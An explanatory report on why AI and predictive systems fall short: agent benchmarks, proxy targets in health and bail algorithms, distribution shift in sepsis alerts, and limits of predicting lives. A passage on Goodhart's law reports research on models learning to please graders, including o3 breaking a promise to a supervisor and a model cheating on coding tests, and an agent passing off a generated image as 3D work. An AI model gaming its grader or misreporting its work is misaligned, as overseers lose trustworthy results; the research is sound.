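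No model passed any task, but Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes AI look worse at the whole job than it is. Epoch is also one small organisation with its own standards, so its results may not apply to other offices.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of jobs. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation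 rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the index's projects. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, found that 45.6% of failed submissions fell short of a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so this figure is not strong evidence that quality was obvious. Agreement on close cases is a better test, and such cases become more common as the models improve.

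### From 2.5% to 41.3%

By July 2026 the best score on the index had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks this gain alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can do work that AI could not do before.

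This is the best evidence against a strict reading of the verifier's law. Advertisements and floor plans have no answer key, yet the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. Part of the rise up to July may have come from a better setup, since the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until that agent accepted it or the budget ran out. Even so, the finished work got much better, which is what matters to a client.

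Scoring whole projects can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It will meet all ten in about 1% of projects. At 82% per requirement, that rises to about 14%, and at 95% to about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows how a model can be nearly good enough for a long time and then become useful quite quickly. It also shows why Epoch's leading models could meet most of the requirements without completing a single task to its standard.

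Ease of checking can't explain all the differences in AI performance between tasks. The Center for AI Safety names music transcription as a job that AI still couldn't do in July, although a musician can check a transcription by playing it. It also found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Performance also depends on what a model can see, hear and operate.

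### Can a model do the marking?

Where no check exists, developers can try to create one by listing the requirements for good work in a rubric or by asking another model to judge the result. If these methods work, they make loosely specified work easier to verify, so improvement on it would be consistent with Wei's argument. Models may also improve at such work because skills learned from easily checked tasks, such as coding, carry over. The index scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

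Rubrics help, but they don't capture everything that makes work good. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics and found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of a professional standard, especially in design, so they had people judge each project as a whole instead. AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work, shows a much smaller gap between rubric scores and overall judgments. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements more often than Opus 5.5 but scores lower in direct comparisons, with 1,785 points to 1,800. On the usual Elo scale, which converts point differences into odds, Opus would win only about 52% of the time.

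Model judges have a more serious problem. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

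One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a mistake can happen. The task was to produce a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the fake, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes computer skills that the models doing the work often lack.

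The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking progress. Training demands more, because the judge must distinguish between good and bad attempts by the same model, and the Center for AI Safety's results don't show that it can. In Epoch's November test, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with such a bias will reward the wrong attempts, and a model can learn to get high scores instead of doing the job well.

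Wei's rule therefore seems right about where AI advances first, but it is a poor guide to what AI will never do. Imperfect graders can still improve a system, as the critic agent did on the index, but they are much less suitable for deciding when the work no longer needs checking.

### A right answer and a good outcome

The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require interacting with other people and those whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Its 41.3% figure therefore applies to work that an evaluator can judge from the finished files. Decisions about medical treatment, benefits or parole also produce files, but their main results are their effects on people's lives.

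The hospital can check the predictions of Kaiser's alert against records of whether patients deteriorated. It is much harder to establish whether the alert helped a particular patient, because nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient without it. Researchers can estimate the average benefit by comparing large groups, but that takes months or years and doesn't show which patients the alert helped. Sometimes people also disagree about what a good decision would be, as with the clinicians who wanted very different thresholds for the ovarian tumour model.

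Learning by trial and error also requires many failures. A model can fail at a proof ten thousand times without harming anyone. A benefits office can check in seconds whether a refusal followed its rules, but it may take months to learn how the refusal affected a family, and by then the family may have lost its home.

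## What goes wrong when the stated goal differs from the real one?

Checking a system's results is little use if people check the wrong outcome. Databases don't record need or safety directly, so designers usually train a learned decision system on a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. When the proxy differs from the real goal, a system can predict the proxy very well and still send help to the wrong people.

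### Cost in place of sickness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained data that outsiders rarely see, namely the inputs, target and scores of one widely used algorithm, along with the patients' later medical records.

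The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone whose predicted cost was above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

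At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same help.

To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on hindsight and only swaps Black patients in, so it isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would do.

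The algorithm predicted cost with almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate Black patients' illness. Removing race from the inputs couldn't prevent that. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis.

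Cost was an understandable choice of target. The programme aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this type. Liu and colleagues add that hospitals have cost data because they collect much of their data for billing.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different targets, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

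| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among the three nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. All three seem to predict reasonably well, so a designer who compared only their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

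The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Keeping the same inputs and training process but changing the target to one that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected for flaws in the scores. In practice, 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

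### Outcomes that nobody sees

The goal of bail decisions seems much clearer. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, and courts record those failures. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict this outcome using records of roughly 750,000 New York defendants.

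If judges had released the same number of people but chosen them by predicted risk, failures to appear would have fallen by up to an estimated 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to an estimated 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges released nearly half of the defendants with the highest 1% of predicted risk, and more than half of those released missed court.

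These estimates have a problem called selective labels. The records show whether defendants released by the judge returned to court, but they contain no such outcome for defendants who stayed in jail. The jailed defendants may differ from the released ones in ways that the judge saw but that aren't recorded in the file.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Relatives of 60 of them come to the hearing, and these defendants each have a 10% risk of failing to return. The other 40 have no relatives there and a 50% risk. A judge who notices this releases only the 60, and six fail to return. A model trained on the results estimates a 10% risk for anyone with this file. If the court then releases all 100 based on that estimate, 26 fail to return.

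Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less by chance, so their caseloads are similar. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the model choose ten more to jail. They can then compare failures among the remaining 80 with failures among the strict judge's 80, without guessing at anyone's behaviour. The model chose better than the strict judges, who picked their extra detainees from across the range of predicted risk.

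This test can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail. For the headline figures, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The lenient-judge comparison partly supports that assumption but can't confirm it for everyone, so the 41.9% figure is less certain than the finding that judges rank risk poorly.

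### Aims that the target omits

Judges may also have had goals other than attendance at court. A judge might care more about violence than about missed hearings, or want to avoid widening the racial gap in jail. A model that beats judges at predicting missed hearings might do worse on these other goals, and a comparison based only on missed hearings would then overstate its advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the aims they could measure. Choosing whom to jail by predicted failure to appear also reduced rearrests, including for violent crime. When they required the model to keep the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail no higher than under the judges, most of the gain remained. This is good evidence against the most obvious alternative explanations, but it can't rule out an aim that the records don't show, such as keeping a defendant's children out of care.

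The risk score used in Virginia sentencing leaves out one of the aims of sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score's recommendations. The largest change would have been relatively more jail for defendants under 23. Young people reoffend more often, so a score that predicts reoffending rates them as higher risk, while judges tended to be lenient with them. That leniency is an error if reoffending is the only measure, but many people would call it mercy or say that a 19-year-old is less to blame.

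Even the outcome that such scores do predict may be a poor proxy for crime. Designers often train them on arrests, because nobody has a list of all crimes. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, note that arrest rates differ by race even for offences that different groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict arrests accurately but crime badly. Kleinberg and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training on missed hearings, though their reassuring results on rearrest still depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

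### Risk and the difference that help makes

Jail almost guarantees that a defendant will be available for trial, so a judge with only that aim mainly needs to know who would flee if released. In a 2015 paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compared decisions like this to taking an umbrella. We know what an umbrella does, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so we only need to find out whether it will rain.

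Liu and colleagues contrast this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who also needs to know how much the drug would help. Y(0) is the outcome if nobody acts, and Y(1) is the outcome if someone does. Each outcome equals 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A risk score estimates the average of Y(0) for people with the same inputs. The benefit of acting is the average of Y(0) − Y(1), but nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

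Imagine a job centre with 100 training places and three groups of 100 jobseekers:

| Group | Long-term unemployed without training | Long-term unemployed with training | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Using a perfectly accurate risk score to allocate training places gives them to group A and prevents five cases of long-term unemployment. Giving the places to group B would prevent 25. Improving the risk score can't close this gap, because its predictions are already right.

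A real US programme had a similar problem. It required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits, but according to Liu and colleagues, a 2003 study found that the predicted length of the spell was largely unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues also looked at supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where a defendant goes home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. The county had recommended supervision according to risk. Supervision seemed to reduce missed hearings a little more among riskier defendants, but the estimated effect was also larger on average for white defendants. Liu and colleagues don't think the data are good enough to base a policy on, but a risk score that may be adequate for deciding whether to jail someone can still be a poor guide to whether to supervise them.

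A prediction of risk is enough when the action works well for nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to people on the brink of homelessness might work this well. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit, because estimating benefit requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions.

The job centre might still choose group A because its members are worst off. It would then value preventing one case in group A at least as much as preventing five in group B, and some people would accept that trade-off. Liu and colleagues object to defending such a choice as efficient when it isn't.

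The care-management programme also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Changing the target from cost to illness brought the scores closer to need, but didn't test whether the neediest patients benefited most from a nurse's attention.

### When people or machines aim at the measure

Even a proxy that starts out good can fail once people begin to aim at it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

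Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Suppose a proxy score P is the real goal G plus an unrelated error E, each measured from its average and normally distributed. Among cases with a given score:

expected G = P × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

If the goal and the error in the proxy vary equally, a case is expected to be half as far above average on the goal as it is on the proxy. A case two points above average on the proxy is probably about one point above average on the goal, and a case six points above is probably about three. The more strongly an organisation selects for high scores, the more error it also selects, and the further the results fall below the scores.

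In this calculation a higher score is still better, but that may change when someone can influence the score directly. A school can raise its test results by teaching less of what isn't tested. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to win points in a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

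Language models raise a harder version of this problem. During training, a model may learn to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of doing what the developers intended. While the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model act in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

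1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

Each copy should follow the leadership if the model cares only about what the leadership wants, or the grader if the model is trying to please the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

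The researchers then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. Some of the invented preferences were trivial, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a made-up EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training.

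The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
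| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early version when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. An ordinary honesty test under those conditions would have favoured the late version, even though its honesty depended more on the grader.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. They also tested a different model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training by another group that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

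The repair that worked for the care-management algorithm may not work here. A model that predicts costs doesn't adjust its output to suit whoever is checking it, so its makers can find the error and change the target. Developers can add training cases in which pleasing the grader and doing the right thing seem to conflict, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will get full marks on those cases too.

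### Should organisations stop predicting people?

Some researchers conclude that the problems are too deep to fix case by case. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises systems that use machine learning to predict what a person will do or experience, and then use the prediction to make a decision about them. Its main example is the scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

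They combine seven objections, three of which are the problems with proxies, interventions and gaming described above. The other four are that the people a system is used on differ from those in its training data, that many social outcomes are hard to predict, that technical fixes can't remove differences in performance between groups, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings that justified the system. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other texts and examined eight consequential uses in detail.

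Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws undo those benefits. Someone who cares only about efficiency should therefore be worried too. They want people to treat each system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws, though they don't call for a complete ban.

Somebody still has to decide, and people deciding without a score make serious errors of their own. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate how risky Black and white defendants really were. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the judges' unequal treatment of comparable defendants.

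People don't seem to make up for this with better predictions, which is consistent with Meehl's evidence. A well-known experiment had found that members of the public could predict reoffending as well as an algorithm. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) replicated this result under the same conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told immediately whether each answer was right, and judges don't get immediate feedback either.

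This reply defeats any argument that treats human discretion as a safe default, but it doesn't show that a particular score is an improvement. Discretion also isn't the only alternative to a score. Liu and colleagues point out that agencies without a model often use priority categories. Some US housing authorities, for example, favour people with local ties or health problems. Such rules can be crude, but applicants can read and dispute them.

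Wang and colleagues are therefore right about who should have to prove what, as long as the proof compares the system with the realistic alternative, which a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't do. The New York bail study provides much of that comparison for the choice between release and jail, although it doesn't address a defendant's ability to contest the score.

### Better targets and disagreements about values

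A better target can solve the problem when people agree on what they want but have measured the wrong thing. The hospital's records already included sickness, and the manufacturer began working on a new target once it saw the results. Going by benefit instead of risk is a similar repair, but it costs more because the organisation has to run trials.

Reoffending and child abuse are harder to measure, because much of what people want to prevent is never recorded. Designers can at least check a proxy against other evidence. Coston and colleagues describe a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries later. That is reassuring about physical harm, but it reveals little about neglect that doesn't lead to hospital treatment.

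Other disputes would remain even if everyone had perfect data. Two people can agree on how often 19-year-olds reoffend and still disagree about whether youth should count in an offender's favour. They can also accept every number in the job centre's table and still give the places to different groups.

People can disagree in the same way about fairness between groups. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed by race. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant the same risk for everyone.

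A high-risk label can carry the same chance of rearrest in two groups and still be wrongly given more often in one of them. Suppose police rearrest 60% of the people a score marks as high-risk and 20% of those it marks as low-risk, in both groups. The score marks 50 of 100 people in the first group as high-risk and 20 of 100 in the second. Among people who are not rearrested, it wrongly marks 20 of 60 in the first group as high-risk, or 33%, but only 8 of 72 in the second, or 11%. Unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the predictions are perfect, no score can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also make these error rates equal, so somebody has to choose between the two standards.

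Even the repaired care-management target combines health with cost, so someone had to decide how much each should count. An insurer and a patient with diabetes might reasonably want different weights, and more claims data wouldn't settle which to use.

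## What goes wrong when the data are incomplete or the world changes?

A system with the right target can still predict badly if its data leave out something important or if new cases differ from the ones it was trained on. These failures have four main causes, which need different remedies. In the table, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

| Cause | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
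| X lacks a decisive fact | The formula has no input for the professor's broken leg | Record the fact, or let someone who knows it step in |
| The mix of cases, P(X), changes | A hospital cancels routine surgery, so its remaining patients are sicker | Test and adjust the system on the new cases |
| The link between inputs and outcome, P(Y given X), changes | Similar houses sell for much less than they did six months ago | Retrain on recent cases, or stop using the system until there are enough of them |
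| The outcome depends on events that no available data foreshadow | An accident ruins a good student's school year | Admit the uncertainty and avoid staking much on the prediction |

A change in the mix of cases and a change in the link between a case's features and its outcome are both forms of distribution shift. Several causes can affect one system at once, as happened with a widely used sepsis alert.

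### An alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, like Kaiser's alert. Epic fitted it to records from three healthcare organisations, and it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour.

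In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where a score of 6 or more set off an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

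Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, and the model flagged 38 patients for each of those.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, didn't call Epic's analysis wrong, but it measured how well the model predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. Warnings are more useful to a hospital when clinicians haven't noticed the sepsis.

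Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and discarded more and more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
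| Only those before that point and before clinicians ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The first version's inputs included antibiotic orders, which are a good sign of sepsis because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect it. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

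The fall to 0.47 isn't entirely due to leakage, because a patient's record also contains fewer test results early on. But this shortage is itself a limitation, because if the first signs of trouble are visible only at the bedside, a model that uses the record has little information until someone notices them and orders a test.

### From one hospital to the next

The first version's accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

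*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025. The sepsis model's average AUC across nine hospitals was 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72. Almost all the variation between hospitals reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well the model will perform at any one hospital.

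That average comes from only three studies, two of which covered overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports Epic's reply that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair point for sepsis, since all three studies tested the first version. Another Epic tool, the Epic Deterioration Index, performed about as well as it had in Epic's own tests, with an average AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.80.

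### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that addressed several of the criticisms and that hospitals could adjust using their own past patients. By August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. They set the threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the test:

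| Health system | Threshold needed | AUC | Alerts that were right | Rate of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 1.8% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version could hardly predict sepsis until a doctor suspected it, but the new one kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before that point, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. In that analysis, its typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

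The thresholds still differed widely, even after local adjustment. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. Let s be the sensitivity, f the share of patients without sepsis who get an alert, and q the rate of sepsis. Then:

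positive predictive value = s × q / (s × q + f × (1 − q))

At MetroHealth, the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and about 4% of those without it. Because only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, roughly one alert in five was right. If the sepsis rate had been 6.4%, as in Oregon, about half would have been right. A change in how common a condition is can therefore change how often alerts are right, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients just as well as before.

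The new version is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. An alert would have had little time to help them, but a hospital might assume the system monitors them.

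Measured performance also depends on how researchers score the predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local adjustment on 31,951 stays in the Boston area. When they judged each stay by its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before it began), the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

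The first method ignores false alarms that a patient set off days before developing sepsis, although a nurse would have had to deal with them. The hour-by-hour figures are closer to what staff experience, but they don't show how an adjusted version would have performed in Boston. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, correct ones.

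A model can be less accurate than advertised and still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined an alert at two children's emergency departments, where it did worse than the vendor had reported. After the departments introduced the alert, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the fall in deaths from 6% to 4% could have been chance.

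### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University in North Carolina has used since 2018, is evidence that a model can keep its accuracy in a new place. Duke's researchers trained this neural network on patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio from 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, although the patients came from another state, several years later and during a pandemic.

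These figures don't show that Duke built a far better system than the first Epic model, which scored 0.63, because the Ohio test covered only the first 36 hours of emergency visits. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second version also did best at the health systems where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 16% to 24% of Sepsis Watch's alerts were correct when thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases. That is close to the 13% to 26% for Epic's second version, though the two studies defined sepsis differently and counted correct alerts over different periods.

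Nobody has compared the two systems on the same patients, so it is uncertain which is better. The Ohio researchers included members of the Duke team, and they ran the model on old records, which can't show whether using it would have helped patients. Their results do show that sepsis models don't always fail outside the place where they were developed.

### When the patients changed in three weeks

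Distribution shift can happen quickly, as it did when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model around the time each hospital admitted its first COVID patient. Three weeks before, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on a typical day. Three weeks after, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, with 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21%) setting one off.

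Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left the hospitals with a sicker group of patients. But even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the figure only to 14%. Since it rose to 21%, the hospitals must also have had more patients with worrying signs.

The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were right. They may have been, since many COVID patients were gravely ill. But the link between the signs and the disease may also have changed. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain mix of fever and fast pulse have a bacterial infection. A new virus then brings in another 100 patients with the same signs, of whom five have a bacterial infection. The true rate falls to 25 in 200, or 12.5%, but the model still estimates 20%. The signs are now less informative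 unless the records show who has the virus, in which case a model could learn to treat the two groups differently.

### How predictable is a life?

Better records and frequent updates would help with many of these problems, but they may not make a person's future much easier to predict. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used a long-running study of US children born around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and persistence, and whether the family suffered material hardship, was evicted, or had a caregiver who lost a job or took job training.

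The researchers could see the outcomes for about half of the families and had to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using advanced machine learning. The organisers scored them with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and someone who always guesses the average has an R² of about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still 89% (the square root of 0.8) of what it would be from guessing the average. With an R² of 0.05, it is 97%.

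The organisers also built a simple baseline with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this baseline. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the children's actual outcomes, so it is unlikely that another clever method would have found a strong pattern the teams had missed.

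The data may have been too limited. The survey had three times as many variables as families, so even with a good method, it would be hard to tell real patterns from chance ones. It also lacked facts that may be essential for prediction. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, a guide for a university course, give eviction as an example. Landlords vary in how readily they evict people, so a dataset about tenants can't fully predict who will lose their home. A larger survey that also covered landlords might allow better predictions.

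Other obstacles would remain. Narayanan and Salganik mention accidents, lottery wins and students who only just get into college. Small misfortunes can also lead to larger ones, as when an eviction costs someone their job. The number of people to learn from is limited too, and societies keep changing. To look for such causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Interviews can uncover events that surveys miss, but explaining a life afterwards is easier than predicting it, and 40 families can't show how much accuracy better questions would add.

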